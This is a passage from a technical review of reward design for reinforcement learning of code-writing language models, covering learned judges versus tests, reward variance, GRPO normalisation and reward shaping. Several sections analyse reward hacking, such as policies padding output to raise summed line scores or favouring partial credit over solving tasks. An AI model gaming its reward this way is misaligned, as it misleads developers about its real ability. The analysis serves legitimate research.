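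The judge's labels don't have to be very accurate for this to work. Suppose that the judge learns from pairs of programs that differ only in a particular fault, and that a share ε of the pairs has the wrong program marked as better. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the judge's estimated probability that the sound program is better equals 1 − ε. The gap between their scores is then

gap = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

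With 20% of the labels wrong, the judge scores the sound program about 1.39 higher than the faulty one. The gap disappears at 50%, and above that the judge scores the faulty program higher. In effect, the judge learns the majority label for each kind of fault and can apply it to tasks whose own tests give the wrong result.

The same reasoning suggests that a judge could correct for some overly strict tests. When a project's tests require a function name that the task doesn't mention, as in OpenAI's example, the judge has little chance to learn that name from other projects. It may therefore give correct patches the same score whatever they name the function.

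But a judge can't learn from its labels to correct an error that recurs throughout them. If none of the tests behind its training data use an empty list, programs that crash only on an empty list get the same labels as correct programs. The judge's underlying language model may have learned in earlier training that such a crash is a fault, but the labels wouldn't train the judge to use that knowledge.

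Zhang found that strong language models can often spot such faults by reading the code. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro read programs written by the small models in the MBPP experiment and had to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the weak tests. Their AUCs were about 0.96 and 0.89, respectively. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged programs it had written itself, its AUC was only 0.62. This was a different set of programs, so the drop may have come from harder programs rather than from difficulty judging its own work. Neither judge had learned from the tests' results, so the experiment doesn't show that training on imperfect labels teaches a judge to see these faults.

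CodeScaler's published AUC can't settle the question either, because it counts every disagreement with the tests against the judge.

### Judges trained on weaker labels

Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how much label quality matters. They trained a second version of CodeScaler, replacing the rollouts for DeepCoder problems with rollouts for KodCode problems, which have machine-written tests. They then used each version to train Qwen3-8B-Base on a third set of problems, rStarCoder. The table also includes the policy they trained on rStarCoder's own tests.

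| Reward on rStarCoder problems | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| rStarCoder's tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |
| Judge trained on KodCode | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
| Judge trained on DeepCoder | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |

The weaker labels reduced the Codeforces score from 15.95 to 11.58. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the judge trained on DeepCoder beat the tests by about 1.8 points, while the judge trained on KodCode trailed them by about 0.8. Training a judge on machine-written tests therefore did not correct enough of their errors to beat another set of machine-written tests. The two training sets also contained different problems, which may explain part of the gap between the judges, and there was only one run for each.

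Zhu and colleagues also tried looser labels on the DeepCoder problems, treating a program as correct if it passed more than 70% of its tests. This lowered the average over four benchmarks from 38.56 to 37.94, mostly because the MBPP score fell by almost five points. Scores rose by 1.1 points on CodeContests and 1.8 on Codeforces. A difference of 0.6 in the average could easily be chance, so this is much weaker evidence than the comparison with KodCode.

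### How much of the judge's lead would better tests remove?

CodeScaler's results don't support the idea that judges beat tests mainly by correcting faulty ones. If they did, CodeScaler's lead should be larger where the tests are worse. Averaged over the two policy sizes, its lead was about 2.9 points over DeepCoder's verified tests, but only 1.7 and 1.4 over the weaker tests of KodCode and rStarCoder. The comparison isn't clean, because the problems differ and CodeScaler had trained on attempts at the DeepCoder problems.

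For short programs, better tests would probably remove only part of CodeScaler's lead. Zhang's upper confidence bound on the benefit of stronger tests is 0.75 points, about half of CodeScaler's 1.55-point lead with the 8B policy on DeepCoder and less than a fifth of its 4.23-point lead with the 14B policy. The models and benchmarks were different, so these fractions are only a rough guide. The gains that Ye and colleagues found suggest that better tests could remove a much larger share of the lead on problems with very few tests.

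Better tests might remove more of the reward model's lead for software agents. The audited SWE-Gym tasks added 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, close to the three points that Shum and colleagues gained by adding SWE-RM to the tests. If SWE-RM helps mainly by crediting sound patches that the tests reject, cleaning up the tasks could produce most of the same gain. But if it helps mainly by ranking failed attempts, the two gains could add up. Nobody appears to have tried both together.

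The missing experiment would compare the same judge with progressively stronger tests. Researchers could train identical policies on one set of problems, using suites of, say, 3, 10, 30 and 100 tests per problem, and check each suite against many different correct solutions so that it doesn't become too strict. They would train another policy on the judge's scores, repeat every run with several seeds, and grade every policy with tests not used in any of the rewards. If faulty tests explain the judge's lead, that lead should shrink towards zero as the suites improve. Retraining the judge on each suite's results would also show whether it can do better than the tests that supplied its labels.

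## Why can a fully accurate reward teach slowly?

A test suite that never makes a mistake can still provide little training signal. If every attempt at a task is wrong and the tests correctly fail them all, the attempts all get the same reward, so GRPO doesn't change the policy. Learned judges may also win because they give different scores to attempts that tests score the same.

### How often all the rewards are equal

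Suppose that a policy solves a task 2% of the time. Eight attempts will all fail with probability 0.98⁸, or about 85%, so only about one group in seven produces an update. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, give the general formula for a group of G attempts at a task with pass rate p:

chance that all rewards are equal = p^G + (1 − p)^G

The variance of a pass/fail reward is p(1 − p), and it is also lowest when the pass rate is near 0 or 1.

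| Pass rate | Variance of the reward | Chance that eight rewards are all equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 99.2% |
| 2% | 0.0196 | 85.1% |
| 25% | 0.1875 | 10.0% |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.8% |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 85.1% |

A task that the policy solves 2% of the time wastes as many groups as one it solves 98% of the time, but the waste matters more on the harder task because the policy still has almost everything to learn. According to *VAPO*, long chains of reasoning make the problem worse because each attempt takes more computation and fewer attempts earn a reward.

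### What reward variance measures

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out how low variance slows learning. They were mainly interested in reward models for chat assistants, but their analysis applies to rewards from any source. For a task x, they define the reward variance as

variance = E[(r(x, y) − r̄)²]

where y is an output sampled from the policy, E is the average over such outputs, and r̄ is their mean reward. This equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independent outputs. With a 2% pass rate, two attempts get different results 3.92% of the time, and half of that is 0.0196.

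Outputs that the policy almost never produces hardly affect the reward's variance. A reward may separate excellent programs from terrible ones and still have almost no variance for a policy that writes only mediocre ones. Razin and colleagues define accuracy as the share of output pairs that a reward puts in the right order, so it ignores how far apart the scores are.

In reinforcement learning, "variance" more often refers to noise in the gradient estimate, meaning how much the update would change if the policy sampled different outputs. This noise harms training, unlike high reward variance, which helps it. A sparse reward can have low variance and still produce noisy updates. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that when successes are rare, the part of the update that comes from them depends on very few samples, often just one. At a 2% pass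 rate, about 93% of the groups of eight that contain a pass contain exactly one. The update then reinforces everything in the one passing program, including choices that had nothing to do with passing.

### Why low variance slows learning

To raise the average reward, training moves the policy's parameters along the gradient

∇E[r] = E[(r − r̄) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

If all the likely outputs have nearly the same reward, r − r̄ is close to zero for each of them, so each contributes little to the gradient. Unlikely outputs may have very different rewards, but they carry little weight in the average. Language models compute their probabilities with a function called softmax, which keeps ∇ log π from growing large enough to make up for the small values of r − r̄.

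The gradient could in principle start small and then grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that low variance also keeps the higher derivatives small, which prevents this. Their Theorem 1 states that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average is taken over the training tasks at the start of training. The limit applies to improvement on any measure, including true quality. Cutting the variance a thousandfold makes the minimum time ten times longer. Lowering the pass rate from 50% to 2% cuts the variance about thirteenfold, making the minimum time about 2.3 times longer. The real slowdown may be larger, because the theorem gives only a minimum. The constant shrinks with the square of the maximum output length, so the formula can't predict how long a real training run will take.

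A perfectly accurate reward can train a model arbitrarily more slowly than one that puts almost every pair of outputs in the wrong order (Theorem 2). In the proof, the accurate reward ranks every output correctly but gives them all nearly the same score. The inaccurate one gives a single good output a score of 1 and gives all the others low scores, mostly in the wrong order.

With the fast reward, the time needed grows at most in proportion to 1/π(y), where π(y) is the policy's initial probability of producing the good output. That factor is 50 if the policy produces it 2% of the time and 10,000 if it does so once in 10,000 attempts. The fast reward therefore resembles an answer key with one correct answer, and like such a key, it works quickly only if the policy already finds that answer occasionally.

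Accuracy itself is not harmful. At almost any level of accuracy, a model can learn quickly or slowly, depending on the reward. For picking the best of several finished outputs, a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal, because the choice depends only on how the reward ranks them.

According to Theorem 3, the best reward also depends on the policy. Suppose two programs solve a task, one by sorting a list and the other by using a lookup table. Reward A gives 1 to the sorting program and −1 to everything else, while reward B gives 1 only to the lookup program. A policy that often sorts and almost never uses a lookup table will learn quickly from A and extremely slowly from B. The reverse is true for a policy that often uses a lookup table and almost never sorts, even if the two policies are equally good on average. The usefulness of a test suite depends on the policy in a simpler way, since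 a strong policy may pass the suite half the time while a weak one fails every attempt.

### Training on the truth and on a proxy

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model trained to answer chat prompts. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the ground truth in place of human preferences. They trained five proxy reward models on its rankings, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own outputs. They also made a perfectly accurate reward that would teach slowly, by dividing the ground-truth scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. They then normalised every reward to the same overall spread.

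| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 0.660 |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 1.000 |
| Ground truth, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 1.000 |

The normalisation set the total variance over all prompts to about 1, so a reward variance of 0.256 means that only about a quarter of the ground truth's variance was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, and the policy can't learn from those differences which of its answers to a prompt is better.

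In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy reward raised the ground-truth score more than training on the ground truth did. With longer training on a proxy, the ground-truth score levelled off sooner and could decline. Training on a shrunken version of the ground-truth reward was much slower than training on the less accurate proxies.

After one epoch, which covered half of the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and 0.83 with the gain in the ground truth. Accuracy on the policy's outputs had a correlation of −0.28 with the ground truth gain, while an average of variance and accuracy had the highest, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of rewards, one of which was built to be accurate but teach slowly, which helps explain the negative correlation.

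The link with true quality was weaker in repeats with Pythia-1B, where reward variance predicted how fast a policy raised its training reward better than how much it really improved. Over four versions of the experiment, the correlation between variance and the gain in training reward was 0.66 to 0.94, compared with 0.26 to 0.41 for the gain in the ground truth.

Tests of four public reward models showed the same limit. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest gains in its own score. But it was inaccurate and never gave the best ground-truth result. In the main comparison, a different reward model was best for each of three policies, as Theorem 3 would suggest, although one of those leads was too small to be conclusive.

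The experiment differs from training on tests because ArmoRM gives continuous scores, and their low variance is a different problem from a sparse pass/fail reward. Theorem 1 covers ordinary language models, but Theorems 2 and 3 assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible output and so can't apply what it learns from one program to a similar one.

All three theorems assume exact gradients, averaged over every output the policy could produce. At a 2% pass rate, the exact gradient is small but usually not zero. In contrast, a group of eight sampled attempts gives an update of exactly zero 85% of the time and a noisy one otherwise.

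### What GRPO's division changes

For the Pythia experiment, Razin and colleagues used an algorithm called RLOO, which compares each output's reward with the other outputs' rewards for the same prompt but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which cancels differences in scale, so the shrunken ground truth should train a model about as well as the original under GRPO. They repeated only the comparison across policies using GRPO, so we don't know whether the proxies would keep their early lead.

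The division can't help when all the rewards are equal, because the formula then divides zero by zero and implementations set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. Even in mixed groups, an uneven split between passes and failures produces a smaller total update. When one of eight attempts passes, the sizes of the advantages add up to about 5.3, compared with 8 when four pass.

Mahrooghi and colleagues derive the size of GRPO's average update for a pass/fail reward:

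size = √(p(1 − p)) × D

D is the distance between the average ∇ log π of correct attempts and that of wrong ones. Without the division, the first factor would be p(1 − p). If D stays the same, a drop in the pass rate from 50% to 2% makes the update 12.8 times smaller without the division and 3.6 times smaller with it.

But the formula uses the true standard deviation, which only a very large group can estimate well. In groups of eight, the first factor becomes the average standard deviation within a group, which is 0.464 at a 50% pass rate and 0.050 at 2%. The update is about nine times smaller at 2% than at 50%, so the division makes up for only a small part of the loss.

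A learned judge seldom gives two attempts exactly the same score, so at a 2% pass rate the policy would learn from almost every group instead of about 15%. The value of the extra updates depends on how well the judge ranks failed attempts. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with repair agents, random scores for failed attempts worked no better than tests alone, which supports this.

### Tasks that the policy never solves

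When the pass rate is exactly zero, more attempts don't help. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run on a task far beyond the starting model's ability, where the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. When the researchers trained the model on these problems, the advantages vanished and the penalty for drifting from the starting model dominated the updates.

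A supposedly dense reward may give a model just as little to learn from. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, had a 1.5-billion-parameter model search for a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never found one. They tried two methods that score each reasoning step by how much it changes the chance of success. The methods estimate that chance by completing the solution several times from that point. No completion succeeded, so every step scored zero.

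Prakash and Buvanesh then estimated those chances with stronger models, which could solve the task 65% or 85% of the time. The reward now varied a good deal, with 50 to 60% of the steps getting a nonzero score, but the policy still never solved the task, and its outputs often turned into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the stronger models were too different from the policy for their estimates to help it.

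Adding easier graphs to the training set did work, without any change to the reward. When the set was half hard graphs and half graphs with five branches of five nodes, the policy learned to solve the hard ones too. Adding graphs with only two branches didn't help, because the policy learned to try two branches and then answer.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports success with a two-stage reward on programming tasks that a policy never fully solves. The policy first trained on the fraction of tests it passed, until it occasionally passed them all, and then on the all-or-nothing result. Training on the fraction alone quickly stopped producing gains. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* also found that partial credit gave a clear lead early in training, but most of that lead had disappeared by the end. In the Pythia experiment, too, the reward that separated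 outputs more widely was better early on, and the accurate one was better later.

### Do tasks with higher variance train better policies?

The variance of a pass/fail reward depends only on the pass rate, so researchers can raise the variance by choosing tasks that the policy solves about half the time. They can therefore test the theory with real answer checkers.

Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small network to predict how much the rewards for a mathematics question would vary, and used it to choose training questions. They tested the method on five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and a pool of more than three million questions. The resulting policies scored 2.7 to 4.3 points higher than policies trained with ordinary GRPO for the same number of steps. They also reached GRPO's final accuracy in 28 to 64% fewer steps. Both methods used the same eight GPUs, with one reserved for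 the network that chose the questions.

But another method in the same experiment, which predicts pass rates and picks questions near a target difficulty, did worse than ordinary GRPO for four of the five models. The two methods look for similar questions, so the results may depend heavily on how well each predicts difficulty.

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test, with 1,668 training runs on six small models and an answer checker as the reward. At each step, their method drew 24 candidate problems and trained on the six with predicted pass rates closest to 50%, plus two chosen at random. With the same number of generated tokens as ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for one model and 0.8 for another. The other four showed no significant gain on the same pool of problems.

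At the standard learning rate, the share of groups containing both passes and failures rose by 8 to 19 points in every setting, but the size of the rise didn't predict where accuracy would improve. A better predictor was whether the policy was likely to fail most of the candidate problems, in which case the method moved training towards easier ones. This rule held in five of six preregistered tests.

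Targeting a pass rate of 25% instead of 50% eliminated the gains on both models. At 25%, the reward variance is still three-quarters of its maximum, and only about one group in ten has the same reward for every answer. Higher variance therefore seems to explain only part of the benefit of choosing problems with pass rates near 50%.

Most of that benefit was speed. For the model that gained most, doubling the budget reduced the lead from 1.9 points to 0.5. Doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO, with no selection of problems, also raised that model's accuracy by 1.9 points. This fits the theory to some extent, because larger steps can partly make up for small gradients. A comparison can therefore favour the higher-variance method only because the other method's learning rate is too low. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) also reports that the learning rate and the number of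 problems per step can change which selection method looks better.

A stronger signal in each update may not be worth the extra computation. Singh and colleagues scored parts of each solution by sampling continuations and checking their answers. After the same number of updates, this method scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO. But the continuations made up 91% of the generated tokens. The method finished 14.3 points behind GRPO with equal token budgets and 7.8 points behind with equal training time.

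*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the relative performance of two versions of GRPO at different points in training. This is only weak evidence that these failures cause poor performance, since a weaker policy will also fail more problems.

### Does sparsity explain the learned judges' wins?

The best support comes from experiments that combined tests or checkers with a learned score. For both Wu and colleagues' repair agents and HERO, nearly all the benefit came from ranking failed attempts. Shum and colleagues also saw faster early progress when their judge replaced the tests entirely. Their algorithm computes advantages as GRPO does, so the scale of the judge's scores can't explain the early lead. It more likely came from updates on groups in which every attempt failed the tests.

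CodeScaler's results fit the sparsity explanation less well. Its lead over tests was larger with the 14B policy than with the 8B policy on two of the three sets of problems, and almost the same on the third. The 8B policy was weaker at the start, so it should have failed more of the same problems and gained more from graded scores. But the 14B policy may have had more groups in which every attempt passed, where tests also provide no signal, so these results don't rule out sparsity.

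The cases where reward models did worse than tests are harder to explain this way, because those models also gave graded scores. AceCoder's policies trained on only the hardest quarter of the questions, where groups with no passing programs should be common, but tests still did better for two of the three policies. In the CodeScaler experiments, the Skywork reward model did worse than tests until the researchers trained it further on pairs of passing and failing programs, although its scores were just as dense before that training.

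## Does a denser reward change the goal, and does it take a learned judge to supply one?

Adding a graded score to a pass/fail reward gives the policy something to learn from when every attempt fails, but it can also change which outputs get the highest reward. Researchers call this reward shaping. The theory of when shaping is harmless dates from the 1990s and applies directly to hybrid rewards.

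### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can add without changing the best policy. They start from a potential, a function Φ that gives every state a number. For a language model, a state is the task plus everything written so far. When the policy moves from state s to the next state s′, it receives the bonus

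F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A program written in three steps passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and its discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the two middle states cancel. If every finished output has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the task and not on the program.

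Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is 0.2 before the policy writes anything. For one program, the potential moves to 0.5, then 0.4, then the final zero, giving shaping rewards of +0.3, −0.1 and −0.4. For another, it moves to 0.9, then 0.95, then zero, giving +0.7, +0.05 and −0.95. Both sets add up to −0.2, so the program with the higher test reward still has the higher total.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the reward, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides about their paper, retells the case of a simulated bicycle that earned a bonus for moving towards its goal and lost nothing for moving away. It learned to ride in circles. If the penalty for moving away had equalled the bonus for moving closer, a full circle would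 have earned no net reward.

A step-by-step judge can create the same problem. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts rewarding each step by its potential with rewarding only increases in potential. If a program's potential stays at 0.9 for a hundred lines, the first method gives those lines a total reward of 90 and the second gives them 0.

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a potential-based bonus totals −0.2 for every rollout, the group mean also falls by 0.2, so the advantages stay the same and GRPO still learns nothing from a group of failed programs. A potential can only help an algorithm that credits each step separately. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover any score that lets ordinary GRPO learn from a group of failures.

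### A score added at the end

Most hybrid rewards add a quality score once, when the output is complete:

reward = test result + λq

Here q is the judge's score, between 0 and 1, and λ is its weight. No later term cancels λq, so a failed output gets a higher reward than a passing one whenever λ(q_fail − q_pass) is greater than 1. With λ = 2, a failure scored at 0.9 gets a reward of 1.8, while a pass scored at 0.2 gets 1.4.

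The formulas of SWE-RM and HERO avoid this by never rewarding a failing output more than a passing one. On a task that the policy can solve, the highest reward goes to an output that passes, and the judge's score only determines which one. Tests alone give all passing outputs the same reward, so adding the judge narrows the goal to a subset of the outputs that the tests already rate highest.

If every pass outranks every failure, the output with the highest reward is still a correct one whenever any output passes. But training raises the average reward, and that could favor a policy with fewer correct answers. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the judge can move either reward up or down by 0.1. A policy that passes 60% of the time and always gets the lowest score averages 0.5, while one that passes 50% of the time and always gets the highest score averages 0.6. If the judge can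 move rewards by b in either direction, a policy can lower its pass rate by up to 2b and still gain, which is 20 percentage points for b = 0.1 and two points for b = 0.01.

### What normalisation does to a small bonus

Making the bonus small doesn't limit the judge's influence when every attempt fails, as HERO's narrow range of rewards showed. If the judge's scores in such a group have mean q̄ and standard deviation σ, GRPO's advantage is

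A = (λq − λq̄) / λσ = (q − q̄) / σ

The weight cancels. A bonus worth a thousandth of a pass produces the same update as a bonus worth a whole pass. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only when the rewards are almost identical.)

On a task with a 2% pass rate, most groups of eight attempts contain only failures, so the judge alone would determine most of the training signal.

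Published methods differ on this. SWE-RM's hybrid and HERO both compute advantages as GRPO does, so their judges have full influence over groups of failures. Cao and He standardise the critic's scores separately and apply the weight afterwards, so the weight keeps its effect. Their critic contributes nothing when every program fails. Ouyang and colleagues turned on a setting called reward scaling for their two ordinary language models and left it off for two diffusion models, which write a program by filling in masked text over many passes. In common GRPO software, that setting controls the division by the standard deviation.

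Skipping the division keeps a small bonus small. If failures earn between −0.1 and 0.1, no advantage in a group of failures can exceed 0.2, while a single pass among eight attempts gets an advantage of about 0.875. But HERO and Wu and colleagues' repair agents got nearly all their benefit from ranking failures, so a developer who shrinks the updates from all-failure groups to limit the damage from a bad judge may lose some of that benefit.

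### Older cases of a substitute reward doing better

The finding that a learned reward can train better than the true one predates RLVR. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving them the true reward. A neural network learned a reward from comparisons between pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. People made the comparisons in some runs, and in others a program picked the clip with the higher true reward. The program's labels therefore contained no information beyond the reward they replaced, which is similar to training a judge on test results.

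On eight robotics tasks, 700 of the program's comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it was better shaped, because it gave positive rewards to all behaviour that usually leads to a high reward. Training on the learned reward also tended to be less stable. The Atari results were weaker. The learned reward came close to the true one on BeamRider and Pong but did not match it on Breakout or Space Invaders.

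Human comparisons produced the clearest win on Atari in the racing game Enduro. An agent that acts at random seldom passes another car, so it seldom earns points. People gave credit for any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their comparisons did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's score. People also did better than the program on a task with a four-legged robot, after the researchers asked them to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In both cases people added knowledge that the true reward lacked or expressed less usefully. But each result with human feedback comes from a single run.

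Satinder Singh, Jonathan Sorg and colleagues developed a general account of such cases around 2010. (This is not the Singh who led the 2026 study of dense rewards in GRPO.) Let J be the designer's goal, and let π_r be the policy that a particular learner ends up with after training on reward r. The optimal reward is

r* = the reward r that makes J(π_r) as high as possible

No reward would give a better result than J itself for a learner with unlimited experience and computation, but a limited learner may score higher on J by training on a different reward.

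Suppose a program has to read its input correctly and then apply the right algorithm, and the policy gets each part right once in 100 attempts. It passes the tests about once in 10,000 attempts, so 1,000 attempts have only about a 10% chance of producing a pass. With a bonus for reading the input, about ten of those 1,000 attempts earn a reward, and the policy can learn that part. Once it has, one attempt in 100 passes. The bonus makes this policy better at the real task, even though a program that only reads its input isn't the goal.

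On this account, the best reward depends on the learner and the training budget. A judge's lead over tests after 250 training steps might shrink if both runs were ten times as long, because the tests would have more chances to reward a rare success.

### Rewards for individual steps

A process reward scores the steps of a solution as well as, or instead of, the end result. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier automated process rewards had improved on rewards for the final result by only 1 to 2%. Its own method scores each step by how much it changes the rate at which a second model, called the prover, reaches the right answer when it continues the solution. If the prover succeeds 30% of the time before a step and 60% after it, the step earns +0.3.

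Progress is the change in the prover's success rate over a step, which makes it a difference in potential with that rate as Φ. Over a whole solution, the progress values add up to the final result (1 or 0) minus the prover's success rate at the start. If that starting rate is 0.3, every correct solution totals +0.7 and every wrong one −0.3, so the total adds no information to the answer checker's result. The extra information is in how the total is divided among the steps. A wrong solution can contain a step worth +0.3, and training can encourage that step.

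Setlur and colleagues credit each step with

Q + αA

where Q is the policy's own chance of success after the step, A is the prover's progress on that step, and α is a weight. The step doesn't lose credit when later steps undo its progress. This makes the method useful, but it also means that the cancellation no longer protects the goal. Suppose that α is 1 and the policy succeeds 60% of the time after step X and 50% after step Y. If the prover's progress is −0.1 on X and +0.2 on Y, then X earns 0.5 and Y earns 0.7, and training favours the step that is worse for the policy.

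The prover therefore has to rank the policy's steps in roughly the right order and give them clearly different scores. The researchers proved that the policy improves more when the prover's progress has higher variance over the policy's steps, and less when the prover and the policy disagree strongly about which steps are good. Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance and accuracy supports this.

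A very strong prover separates steps poorly because it can recover from almost any bad step. Suppose the policy succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% of the time after another. A prover that takes the best of four attempts succeeds 34% and 76% of the time, which widens the gap from 20 points to 42. With the best of 32 attempts, the rates are about 97% and 100%, and the gap nearly disappears. When the researchers rewarded policies with a strong prover's success rate, the policies learned only to rephrase the question.

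The gains were much larger than earlier ones. The researchers trained two policies on competition mathematics, starting from Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Adding the progress reward raised accuracy by more than 7% over training on final answers alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies, even though both soon outperformed it.

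A neural network predicted the prover's success rates, but its training labels came from sampling continuations and checking their answers. In principle, a developer could sample and check continuations throughout training without a learned judge. Singh and colleagues' 2026 experiment showed how much computation that takes. Here the learned model mainly reduces the computation needed for a mechanical measurement.

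### Line-by-line rewards for code

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, built a similar reward for programs. They cut a program off after a given line and had the policy complete it up to 20 times. If any completion passed the tests, they labelled the lines before the cut as correct. They used a binary search to find the first line after which no completion passed, and trained a reward model to predict the labels.

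During training, the average line score was weighted by 0.25 if the program failed its tests and by 0.025 if it passed. Line scores run from −1 to 1, so failing programs earned at most 0.25 and passing programs at least 0.975. An earlier version of the reward summed the line scores instead of averaging them, which let the policy earn more by writing extra lines, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment with step scores.

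The researchers also used the reward model without changing the reward. Their algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward a partly written program will earn, and computes advantages from those predictions. They initialized this network with the reward model's parameters. The table averages scores on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench for two policies, one from the Qwen family and one from ByteDance's Doubao family.

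| Use of the reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Doubao-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None (tests alone) | 54.6 | 51.7 |
| Line rewards added to the tests | 56.0 | 53.7 |
| Starting point for PPO's second network | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Both | 56.6 | 54.8 |

Starting PPO's value network from the reward model helped as much as the line rewards did. PPO could therefore get much of the benefit without changing the goal, by estimating more accurately which parts of a program led to the test result.

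The gains also depended on the reward model's training data. Doubao-Lite scored 28.2 on LiveCodeBench when trained with tests alone. Using the reward model for both line rewards and PPO's second network raised the score to 29.8 when the reward model was trained only on failed programs with a recoverable beginning. Three broader selections of reward model training data led to scores between 26.9 and 27.8, lower than with tests alone.

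Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They changed or rewrote individual lines of correct programs, labelled the results by running tests, and trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on them. A 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained with this reward model solved 35.2% of the programming problems in APPS+. StepCoder, an earlier method that uses compiler feedback and no learned process reward, had reported 36.1%.

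Their best result, 38.8%, came from DPO, a method that trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse code, without a reward model. That run also divided programs into blocks instead of lines. With line-by-line data, DPO reached 36.7%, 1.5 points above the policy trained with the reward model. Ye and colleagues report that the reward model was only about 75% accurate during its training, which may explain why that policy did worse.

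### Dense rewards without a learned judge

The simplest denser reward is the share of tests passed. A program that passes them all still earns the most, but the wrong policy can again earn a higher average. A policy that always passes nine tests out of ten averages 0.9 without ever solving the task, while one that solves the task 80% of the time and otherwise passes nothing averages 0.8. This may help explain why partial credit has sped up early progress in some experiments without improving the final result.

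DAPO discards groups in which every output passes or every output fails. This never changes which of two outputs is better, but it takes extra computation. At a pass rate of 2%, developers have to sample about 6.7 groups of eight, or 54 programs, for each group they keep. At 25%, they need only about 1.1 groups. A judge's graded scores could therefore save much more computation on hard tasks than on moderately difficult ones, if the judge ranks failures well.

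Error messages can show which part of a program failed. In *RLTF*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used them to penalise only the line that caused a crash, and also graded programs by the share of tests passed. With ordinary test feedback, their 770-million-parameter model solved 1.37% of 5,000 APPS problems on the first attempt. The line penalties raised this to 1.41%, and grading by the share of tests passed raised it to 1.45%, a gain of only about two problems each time. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the gains were clearer, from 18.31% to 19.32% and then 19.92%.

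Compilers and code editors can even supply a potential. In *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, Zhang (2025) designed one for coding agents (this is not the Zhang who ran the MBPP experiment with stronger tests):

Φ = −w_D D + w_S S + w_A A

D is the number of errors and warnings in the code, S measures whether a proposed edit is safe to apply, and A measures confidence that the agent has found the intended piece of code. The w terms are weights. In one example, a step removes three errors, raises S from 0 to 1 and raises A by 0.24. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the reward is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024, or 1.924.

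Zhang also subtracts a penalty for failed tool calls, and notes that the penalty may change the best policy. The cancellation also requires the potential to end at the same value in every rollout. Otherwise, an agent that finishes with fewer warnings gets more reward, whether or not its code works.

The best evidence that a dense reward doesn't need a learned judge still comes from Cui and colleagues, who rewarded their repair agents for progress on the tests and got about twice the gain they got with a judge.

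### Five rewards on four models

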